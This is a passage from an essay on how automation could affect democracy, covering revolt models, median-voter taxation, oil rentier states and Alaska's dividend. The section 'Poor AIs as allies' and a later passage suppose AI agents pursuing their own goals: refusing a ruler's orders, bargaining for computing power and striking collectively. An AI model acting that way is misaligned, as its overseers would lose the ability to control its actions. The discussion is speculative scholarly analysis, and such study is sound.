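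The example simplifies the result. Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to the paper in 2018. The version Acemoglu teaches at MIT (*Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, 2026) has a middle range in which the elite extend the vote only some of the time and revolts sometimes happen. The elite can also promise somewhat more if they expect the poor to punish a broken promise at the next opportunity, but the poor will still not believe promises beyond some limit.

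In Acemoglu's lectures, the elite can also pay for repression. Democracy then appears only at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal society the poor have little to gain from revolt, and in a very unequal one they would vote for taxes so high that the elite prefer repression.

Repression has a large advantage in the example above, because the elite need it only in dangerous years, while voters would tax them every year. Even if repression used up the elite's entire income one year in 25, they would keep an average of about 55 a year, compared with 40 if they extended the vote. Elites in that position would share power only if they could not count on repression, for instance because soldiers might refuse to shoot.

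### Fear and other motives

The historical record fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in Hyde Park a year before the 1867 reform. In Sweden, the Conservatives gave way in November 1918, after labour protests that they took for the start of a revolution. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, when the economy was collapsing and army units were in revolt.

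Acemoglu and Robinson consider rival explanations for why elites extended the vote. One is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded them, but educated Swedes and Germans could read Rousseau long before their countries became democratic. Another is that parties were looking for new voters. Yet the British Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, which added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where their support lay, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote, and suggest that this was easier because it moved little money from rich to poor.

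In his lectures, Acemoglu mentions another theory, that factory owners wanted an educated workforce and expected a broader electorate to pay for schools. He thinks some of the statistical evidence supports the theory of revolutionary threat but that "much remains to be done". Which of these two theories is right may not matter much for an automated economy, because owners of robots would need neither educated workers nor loyal soldiers. The most hopeful explanation is that values changed, since people could keep believing in equal votes after their work had lost its economic value.

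### The tax that the median voter wants

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that poor people with the vote will use it to tax the rich. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gives the standard account of how much they will take. In its model, everyone pays the same percentage of their earnings and receives the same grant, so anyone who earns less than the average gets back more than she pays. The poorer a voter is, the higher the tax she wants, so under majority rule the median voter, whose income is in the middle, decides. A few very high earners pull the average above her income, which gives her a reason to vote for redistribution.

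The median voter doesn't tax away everything because people work less when taxes rise. Suppose each percentage point of tax lowers everyone's earnings by 1 percent of what they would earn without the tax. If the median voter earns 80 percent of the average, she wants a tax of about 17 percent, counting the value of the free time she gains by working less. If she earns half the average, she wants 33 percent. If she doesn't work at all, she wants 50 percent, the rate that raises the most money.

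Many forecasts rely on this logic. Automation would lower the median voter's earnings relative to the average, so she would vote for more redistribution, and democracy would correct much of the inequality. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

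Meltzer and Richard's model contains no capital. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, added capital income and assumed that the government cannot tax it. In their model, people who grow richer from their investments work less, which leaves fewer high wages to tax, so the median voter chooses a lower rate. They tested this on 15 rich countries between 1960 and 2007, using the income share of the top 1 percent as a proxy for inequality in capital income. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with a fall in government spending of about 2.6 percent of GDP. After they controlled for that share, greater wage inequality was associated with larger government, as Meltzer and Richard predicted.

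The measure is crude because the top 1 percent also earn large salaries. Still, American states show a similar pattern. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support for the original theory in state budgets from 1979 to 1991, and Luo and Zhang, in *Inequality and the Size of US State Government*, found that inequality in capital income goes with smaller state governments. By contrast, *On the Size of US Government* extends the theory to savings and wealth, assumes that all income is taxed, and predicts total transfers close to actual US levels. The theory seems to work best where the government can tax the sources of rich people's wealth, which is hard when capital is mobile.

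Even where the government can tax the rich, voters may want something other than transfers. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that becoming a democracy does not reliably lower inequality. Jacobs (2026) points out in *What is Work For?* that workers who lose out to automation have often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which do not support wider transfers. In his survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of the workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120 percent of their salary to stop. Workers who value their job for its purpose, company or status became more convinced that politics is "rigged" when they expected AI to damage their industry. A grant would not replace what they feared losing, so they might not vote for the party that offers the largest one.

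### More reason to revolt and less chance of winning

A simpler version of Acemoglu and Robinson's game is enough to show what automation could change. Let h again be the rich's share of income, m the share of output that a revolt destroys, and q its chance of success. If the poor do nothing, they have 1 − h. If they revolt and win, they share 1 − m, and if they lose, they get nothing. Revolt pays when

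q(1 − m) > 1 − h

In the following table, m is 0.5.

| Rich's share (h) | Chance of success (q) | Expected gain from revolt | Income without revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | No |

In the first row, the poor would give up 60 percent of a working economy for half of it. In the second, which resembles an economy where machines do most of the work, they have almost nothing to lose. In the third, automated police and armies have cut the chance of success to 2 percent. At this level of inequality, revolt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 percent. The real threshold is probably higher, because a failed rebel can lose her life as well as her income, and she must trust millions of others to take the same risk.

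The formula also implies that the rich must leave the poor at least q(1 − m) of income to avoid a revolt, which is 1 percent in the third row. In an economy that had grown a hundredfold, that would be enough for poor people to live comfortably, though without much power. But the minimum falls with q, and it would be only 0.005 percent if a revolt's chance of success were one in ten thousand.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, suggests that industry helped democracy spread by giving elites more to fear from ordinary people and less to fear from their votes. Automation would reverse both changes. Elites could put down protests with machines, and a majority living on transfers would have good reason to vote for larger ones. Because democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, after being rare for some five thousand, Garfinkel thinks a return to dictatorship is more likely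 than not. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a similar case, and the political scientist Carles Boix expects AI to help states monitor and repress people.

The long historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of those dictatorships ruled over farmers, and an automated economy would differ from theirs about as much as from ours. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, because even if future rulers were no crueler than usual, having reliable machines would give them less reason to compromise.

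### Strikes and revolts

Acemoglu and Robinson treat strikes, riots and mutinies as a single threat, but automation would affect them differently. Rebels try to take the owners' property, so they stand to gain more in a more unequal economy. Strikers withhold their work, which hurts owners only as long as the owners need it.

In Korinek's example of an economy with 99 machine workers for every human one, the workforce would shrink by only 1 percent if every human went on strike. The owners could make up for the loss by building one more machine for every 99 they have. Strikes would therefore become ineffective well before all human jobs disappeared.

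Workers still have bargaining power for now. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes how American dockworkers demanded a ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They won protection against fully automated equipment, though not a total ban. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts after almost five months on strike. Governments also depend on workers for tax revenue. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States and 46 percent in Britain.

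### Taking the vote away

The model explains why an elite with all the power would share it. Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so an elite that wanted to exclude them would have to take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can do this, arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But it happened in one of their own cases, France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

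A coup usually requires thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with it. If machines did their jobs, a small group might only need to control the machines. People's existing right to vote would still protect them as long as elected governments had that control, so who commands automated forces matters at least as much as the tax code.

The elite might not need to abolish elections. In a later model in Acemoglu's lectures, a small elite can buy influence over a democracy, for example through lobbying or bribery. When citizens gain the vote, the elite spend more, until they are as likely to get their way as before. Ordinary citizens do not match the spending, because each would pay the full cost of her contribution but receive only a tiny part of the benefit. If democracy limits what money can buy, elections do make a difference.

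*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper from May, applies a related concern to technology companies. The enormous investment AI needs has concentrated capital and given the industry a stronger interest in regulatory capture, meaning influence over the agencies that are supposed to regulate it. The paper also finds that forecasts disagree widely about which jobs AI threatens, which may help explain why public opinion remains unsettled. Voters who don't know whether they will lose out are hard to organise against a company that knows exactly which rule it wants changed before it builds a data centre.

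### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel reply to Garfinkel that people can have power either because they are necessary for production or because they are capable of destruction. Automation would end the first kind of power but might spread the second, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that surveillance might make revolts easier to prevent, but cheap weapons might leave rulers with more to fear from citizens than they have today.

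But a weapon held by one angry person gives her power without giving any to the public. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million would release a virus. If generous transfers persuaded half of them not to, the rich would still face 50 people, any one of whom could cause a disaster. The rich might get more safety for their money by watching everyone, or by moving somewhere a virus could not reach them. Blackmail also has a commitment problem, because someone who has been paid once can make the same threat again.

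Cheap weapons would be more useful to citizens who could act together under leaders able to make and keep a deal. A disciplined movement that could shut down power stations for a week, and turn them back on once its demands were met, would have roughly the bargaining power a trade union has now. Trammell and Patel hope for something like this, with enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. They compare it to going to the gym, which people who work at desks now have to do because their jobs don't keep them fit as a side effect, as physical work once did.

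In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho describe a deliberately extreme version, in which citizens own machines fitted with "kill switches" and could turn them off together, like workers going on strike. This would solve some of the problems with weapons, because an idle factory harms its owner without killing anyone. But somebody must make sure new machines have the switches. If the number of machines doubled every year and none of the new ones had switches, the share that citizens could turn off would fall from 100 percent to 12.5 percent in three years. The scheme therefore needs a government that already answers to citizens, and would work best if a country adopted it to protect its democracy before that democracy was in danger.

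### Why rich countries pay people who do not work

Trammell and Ho also reply that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. People therefore do not always have to be useful to receive an income.

This counterexample refutes the crudest version of the pessimistic argument but is weaker against Garfinkel's version, because pensioners have several protections apart from their work. They vote, and Meltzer and Richard noted that a larger retired population increases the demand for redistribution. Most workers also expect to grow old themselves and have parents whom they would otherwise have to support. Disabled people are a better test, since they are a minority and many taxpayers don't expect to become disabled, but they too live in countries where the wider public can vote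 and strike. These transfers show that a democracy will support people who don't work, but not that a country would remain a democracy if hardly anyone worked.

Trammell and Ho explain how such a system could last without workers. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others help to punish him by paying the taxes that fund the courts. Each pays because he expects the rest to punish him if he stops. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock could upset this arrangement, or that the wealthy could renegotiate it among themselves.

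How likely that is depends partly on how many taxpayers there are. Millions of people would find it hard to agree to stop paying on the same day, and anyone who stopped alone would face prosecution. If a hundred families owned nearly everything, they could quickly agree to stop. Spreading ownership widely would therefore make transfers safer, even if it did not change anyone's average income. The closest existing test is an oil state whose rulers have never needed their citizens' work.

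### Poor AIs as allies

Goldstein and Salib also question whether rulers could rely on automated armies, because AI agents might have goals of their own. If these agents owned little, they might want large transfers from the rich, which would put them on the same side as poor humans in the bargaining game.

This could help people, because a ruler who suspected that his robot police might refuse an order could not treat the chance of a successful revolt as zero, and would again have a reason to compromise. But he could compromise with the robots alone, offering them computing power in return for their loyalty and leaving everyone else with nothing. Unlike human soldiers, who have parents, children and neighbours among the people they might have to shoot, AI systems need not have any ties to the public.

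Even if the alliance held, AI agents could far outnumber people. If a country had 100 million people and 10 billion AI agents, and the agents won an equal grant for every person and agent, people would receive about 1 percent of the money. If each agent also had a vote, the median voter would be an AI, and its preferences would determine the tax. The reply also assumes that AI systems do not reliably obey the people in charge. Most AI safety researchers are trying to prevent AI from pursuing goals of its own. If they succeed, this check on a ruler would disappear unless someone else could control his orders.

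### Keeping work valuable

*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* Acemoglu argues that liberal democracy depended on a promise of shared prosperity as well as on elections and rights, and that this bargain broke down as industry gave way to services. The educated grew richer and took over the centre-left, while many workers moved to the right. He doubts that liberal democracy could survive if half or more of the population became jobless and felt dispensable. He would rather prevent this, and recommends a stronger safety net, more redistribution, limits on large technology companies and AI designed to make workers more productive.

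The case for "pro-worker AI" starts from a distinction between automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, and innovation that creates new tasks for people. Acemoglu told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) that he is not against automation, but that wages grow broadly only when new tasks appear alongside it. He estimated that such tasks now account for 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do. He also thinks companies have a choice. Carmakers in Japan and South Korea redesigned jobs and created new tasks when they brought in robots, while American companies did not.

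Cowen objected that automation has accompanied rising wages since the Industrial Revolution. He cited a study of France that found no harm to labour's share of income, and said that the American share had fallen only from 62 to 60 percent when pay in company stock is counted. Acemoglu answered that automation clearly lowers labour's share within firms and industries, even if other changes hide this in national figures, and that industrial robots lowered the wages of the workers they competed with. They are partly talking about different things, since wages can rise while labour's share falls if the economy grows enough.

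Trammell and Patel make the more basic objection that any programme to keep human labour permanently essential is hopeless. If AI can do all the work that people do, it can also do the new tasks, and only a legal ban or a preference for human service would reserve any of them for people. Acemoglu's proposal is therefore a policy for the years before full automation.

Those years could matter a lot for the bargain. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030, workers receive 45 percent of American income, so a general strike would still be ruinous for owners. Workers could use the threat of a strike to demand wages, as unions usually do, or bans on particular machines, as the dockworkers did. They could also demand public control over automated police and armies, and that control would still protect them after their labour had lost its value.

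## Oil states as evidence about governments that do not need their citizens' work

Some governments already rely on money that few of their citizens help to earn. Oil provides about 75 percent of the Saudi state's revenue, according to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Most of that money is what economists call rent, the part of a price that exceeds the cost of production. If a barrel costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $60, and whoever controls the well can collect it with a small workforce. A state that relies mainly on rent from abroad is called a rentier state.

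AI could give other governments a similar income. If oil money has made rulers less answerable to the public, taxes on AI companies might do the same in countries that are now democracies.

### From oil wells to data centres

Drago and Laine argue that governments look after people because people bring in money and can help remove a ruler. Suppose a school place costs $100,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime tax payments by $150,000. The government gains $50,000 even if it doesn't care about the pupil. If AI does all the work she could have trained for, the place still costs $100,000 but no longer raises her tax payments. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay those teachers.

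Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if AI pushed the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies towards the share that oil provides in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

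In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people influence governments, markets and culture both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because these systems cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. On this account, people could lose most of their influence without any AI system rebelling, if employers and ministries simply kept choosing the cheaper and better worker.

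It is natural to hope that a government would restrain the companies, or that public opinion would restrain the government. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can also work against people:

1. Companies replace workers with AI and grow richer. They spend some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.
2. The government collects less from wages and more from AI profits, so it has a reason to drop rules that slow automation. It also worries about falling behind rival states.
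3. People get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems. As they come to trust these systems, they object less when AI takes over the work of officials.
4. A government with few human officials and soldiers can more easily ignore those who still object, and the companies can automate further.

Each step benefits whoever takes it, so the process needs no conspiracy.

Attempts to stop the process can shift the problem elsewhere. A worker who pays $15,000 a year in tax has something the government wants. If she loses her job and receives a $30,000 grant, the government can threaten to withhold money she needs. She may be better off than before, but she is in a weaker position to criticise a minister. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the government doesn't help much if AI systems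 have shaped what the voters want.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing in describing these pressures than in showing that they would prevail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by such accounts, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to elect a government that stops companies from building data centres. Oil states might provide evidence on whether voters could still do so.

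### Does oil prevent democracy?

Oil money could keep a ruler in power by paying for more police or buying off opponents. It could also let him leave people untaxed, so that they have less reason to demand a say in how he spends it. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand representation, although it had led to revolts.

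Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the general claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He also allowed for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD and the country's earlier score. In a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 percent of GDP, oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and produces little rent.

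The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points in five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if its average income were $8,000.

Oil states may also have something else in common that discourages democracy. When Ross controlled separately for the countries of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent. He reported in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant in a "fixed-effects" test, which excludes permanent differences between countries by tracking changes within each one. His result therefore depended heavily on comparing countries such as Kuwait with countries that had always been different.

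In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time with data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, resource wealth went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests, some of which covered 163 countries, also found no evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic.

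Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about most of history but wrong about recent decades. No country produced oil before 1860. In 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person (at 2007 prices), compared with 49 in 2006. Most of the two centuries of data therefore contain very little information about oil.

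They also objected to judging oil's effect from oil countries alone, because that doesn't show how those countries would have changed without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized much more.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
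| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

The figures are the percentage chance of a move to democracy in any one year. At the rates in the last row, a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years would be 56 percent if it had little or no oil, 29 percent if it had at least $100 of oil per person, and 15 percent if it had at least $500.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies controlled most of the oil trade outside the West and kept most of the rent. Governments then forced the companies to accept new contracts or seized their assets. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove this was the cause.

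The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the effect began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. By the same paper's estimate, oil income explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation over time in the scores of oil-rich dictatorships.

Even so, the timing has held up in later work. Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data statistically and sided with Andersen and Ross against Haber and Menaldo. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross's 2013 review of the field, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is narrower than the claim that oil makes countries less democratic, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on existing democracies. The oil record therefore gives more reason to expect that AI revenue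 would prolong a dictatorship than that it would bring down a democracy.

### Norway and Saudi Arabia

When prospectors found a large oil field in Norway's waters in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that the country already had a competent civil service with little corruption, reliable courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Voters could remove politicians who wasted the money. The state now takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax, and by 2025 it had saved more than $300,000 for every Norwegian.

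Saudi Arabia had been a kingdom for six years when an American company found oil there in 1938. It had no elected parliament then and has none today. By 1980 the state had bought out the American owners. The royal family could provide public services and keep taxes low without giving the public control over the budget.

Drago and Laine conclude from such cases that democracy has to be in place before the wealth arrives. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries such as the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, but less so for China, whose ruling party could use AI revenue as other authoritarian governments have used oil revenue.

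Norway is a poor test of how a democracy behaves when it no longer needs its citizens' work. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxing what Norwegians earn and spend. Norwegian nurses and engineers can also still go on strike. A fully automated country would collect almost no tax on wages, and no democracy has been in that position.

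A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The same is true of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine also discuss a closer match, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power, and both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor while the president's circle took the oil money.

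Irwin and colleagues overlook this difference when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A ruler who doesn't need his people's work may still give them food and medical care. Eibl and Hertog think he does so when he fears a revolt, much as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Sultan Qaboos of Oman had good reason to fear one, since he came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country.

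Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of generosity would survive automation, because better surveillance and armed drones might permanently remove the threat of revolt. They may be right, but Oman counts against the prediction that people will be destitute as soon as the state can live without their taxes. It is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, in which people live well but have little say, since Omanis gained hospitals and schools under an absolute monarch who could decide how much to spend on them.

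### Are AI profits the same kind of income?

Goldstein and Salib think that Kulveit and colleagues have misapplied the theory. They cite the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987), whose definition of a rentier state many specialists on the Middle East accept. It sets three conditions: foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent". Beblawi added that even a substantial rent from inside the country was not enough to make a state a rentier state.

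Goldstein and Salib point out that a country that taxed private AI companies heavily would not fit this definition, because the money would come from its own economy and the state would have to collect it from private owners. If the owners refused to pay or threatened to shut down production, the state would lose revenue, just as it does now when workers strike. Goldstein and Salib see little difference between a state that depends on owners of capital and one that depends on workers.

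They also reject the idea that the economy would stop serving human wants. If the government taxes AI profits and gives the public most of the money, the public will do most of the spending, and companies will produce what people want to buy. This reply is correct if the transfers continue, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep paying people it no longer needed.

The statistics on oil give Goldstein and Salib some support. Oil states became democracies about as often as other countries while private companies kept most of the rent, but less often after governments took control of the industry. Andersen and Ross mention a 2010 book by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who argue that oil does harm only where the government dominates the industry. Private ownership may therefore protect the public even when the owners are unpopular foreign companies.

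However, when Beblawi was writing, a large domestic income usually required many citizens to work, so a government that wanted the income had to keep them reasonably content. In a fully automated economy, the income could come from domestic robot factories with almost no employees, and the government would not need many citizens to collect it. The third part of Beblawi's definition would then fit AI even better than it fits oil.

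Owners would also find it harder to strike than workers would. If a surgeon refuses to operate, the government can arrest her but still can't use her skill. If the owner of a data centre switches it off, the police can take the building and have someone else, or another AI system, turn it back on. The oil companies had engineers, tankers and customers that their host governments lacked, but still lost most of their wells within a few years. Domestic shareholders might be safer because they can vote, especially if there are millions of them.

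### One owner, a few companies, or billions of AIs

Goldstein and Salib complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would own the AI. They list four possibilities, each of which would make the government depend on a very different group of people.

If the government owns a single dominant AGI, the profits go straight to the treasury, and nobody has to agree to pay them. Goldstein and Salib's reply does not cover this case, because it relies on private owners who can refuse to pay. A dictatorship with such an AGI would resemble Saudi Arabia with an oil field that never ran dry. A democracy might manage the AGI as Norway has managed its oil, but the public's only power over the government would be its ability to enforce the result of an election.

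If a handful of companies compete fiercely, the government needs them. If five of them paid 80 percent of all taxes, ministers would have a strong reason to listen to their boards. Goldstein and Salib answer that a democracy could easily expropriate the companies. They use selectorate theory, which explains policy by the number of supporters a leader must keep happy. An elected leader needs about half the voters, and a company has far too few owners to supply those votes. She would gain more votes by seizing the company and sharing the proceeds than by protecting it. Goldstein and Salib think the arrangement is stable as long as a small minority of voters generates most of the output.

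Such a seizure would stop companies from having too much power, but the government would then own the AI, as in the first case. It would also require police who obey the elected leader and can overpower whatever guards the data centres.

Goldstein and Salib's reply works best if cheap models can do most valuable work and ownership is broad. A government that collected small sums from 50 million households would have to worry about evasion, lawsuits and the next election, as governments do today. But a household can't earn much from a model unless it also has computers, energy and often robots. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, which is plausible if redistribution starts while ordinary people still have enough power to insist on it.

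In their last case, billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour to pay for energy and computing. The government would then depend on non-human taxpayers. If AIs paid 95 percent of the taxes and could strike together, the old link between taxation and representation would favour them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could cap the AIs' share of the vote. A cap would protect human voters in elections, but the AIs could still threaten to strike, and the government would have to take that threat more seriously than a protest by people who live on its grants.

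### Soldiers, clerks and the price of oil

Oil states differ from an automated economy in ways that could make evidence from them overstate or understate the danger to democracy. Most oil dictatorships were poor and undemocratic before the money arrived. Ross found much less damage in richer countries, so if AI worked like oil in other respects, his overall results would exaggerate the danger to a rich democracy.

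One difference between oil and AI is that oil revenue can collapse. Ross cites a study of Jordan, which had little oil and relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. The prospect of running out of oil also gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia has tried to improve its treatment of women while trying to diversify its economy. AI does not run out, so a government that lived on it might never need to make such an effort.

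Oil states also sell oil to countries where people still work and buy weapons, machinery and expertise from them, which gives their rulers a reason not to offend those countries. If every large economy were automated, rulers would have no such trading partners.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no oil state has automated its army or its administration. A Gulf monarch can do without most of his subjects' taxes, but he still needs officers who will obey him and clerks who will process his payments. Several Gulf monarchies employ a large share of their citizens in government offices while foreigners do much of the other work.

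The uprisings of 2011 hint at what could happen if a ruler no longer needed local people to keep order. Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the protesters in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned within two weeks. Bahrain's oil monarchy, which had recruited many of its police officers abroad, crushed the protests there and brought in Saudi troops. The two countries differ in many other ways, including the religious divide between Bahrain's Sunni rulers and its Shia majority. Bahrain's king also still depended on people from outside the country, since the foreign officers he paid could go home and Saudi Arabia could have refused to help.

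## Dividends, public funds and shares for every citizen

Every October, Alaska starts paying the same sum to almost everyone who lived there throughout the previous year. The money comes from a state fund built on oil revenue, and people don't have to be poor or out of work to get it. Several plans for sharing the income from AI are modeled on Alaska's payments.

Trammell and Ho order such plans by how much control citizens would get over the capital that earns the income. Control matters because citizens who have it can do more if the payments stop. The comparison does not cover which taxes would raise the money or how much of GDP they would take.

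### From donations to off switches

Citizens who depend on philanthropy control nothing. Robot owners might keep giving money to everyone else because they value one another's cooperation and happen to cooperate only with owners who donate. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Under this plan, citizens influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate its owners. Universal basic services would provide free food, housing and other necessities instead of cash. Trammell and Ho don't include these services in their ranking, but they belong beside basic income because citizens own no capital under either plan. Services probably leave people a little less independent than cash, which they could save, use to buy shares or spend on emigrating.

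With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the returns. As a shareholder, it can vote on what companies do, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens, who vote and collect dividends themselves. At the far end of the ranking, citizens own machines with switches they can use to shut them down.

| Plan | Who could end the payments | What a recipient could do |
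|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Appeal to them |
| Basic income | The government or legislature | Vote, protest, or sue if the law gives her a right to the money |
| Basic services | The government or legislature, by closing or rationing services | Vote, protest, or sue for access |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government, by keeping the returns or spending the fund | Vote, or sue if a constitution protects the fund |
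| Basic capital | Companies, by withholding dividends; the government, by seizing shares | Vote as a shareholder, sue, or sell and buy something else |
| Switchable capital | Anyone who could disable the switches or replace the machines | Turn her machines off |

The ranking is rough, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. A hundred million people with one share each would rarely manage to vote together, while a public fund with half the votes could quickly replace a company's board. If voters controlled the fund, they might have more say over the company than if they owned the shares themselves.

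### Alaska's fund and Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution originally banned the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), its drafters in the 1950s considered the practice "a fiscal evil" because they wanted the legislature and governor to decide every year what the state could afford. In the 1970s, when the state was about to receive a lot of oil money, Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of it for later generations and keep politicians from wasting it. Voters approved the necessary exception to the ban in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenue now goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment.

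The amendment was much less specific about the fund's earnings, which go into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1980 the legislature decided to pay some of them to residents, with more for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that the unequal payments violated equal protection, so the first dividends, paid in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone.

A statute set the formula for later years. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, and each of 600,000 eligible residents would receive $3,500.

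In May 2016, the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion under this formula. Governor Bill Walker then used his line-item veto, which lets him reduce single items in a budget, to cut the sum to $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July without holding one. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid. Walker later called the veto by far his most difficult decision as governor and told the Associated Press (2017) that it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

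State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's earnings permanently to dividends, which a governor could not then veto. In August 2017 the state supreme court rejected this argument. It found no evidence that voters in 1976 had understood the amendment that way, and ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The losing side complained, in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, that governors and legislators could now ignore a law requiring them to pay the dividend.

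| Year | Payment to each eligible resident |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
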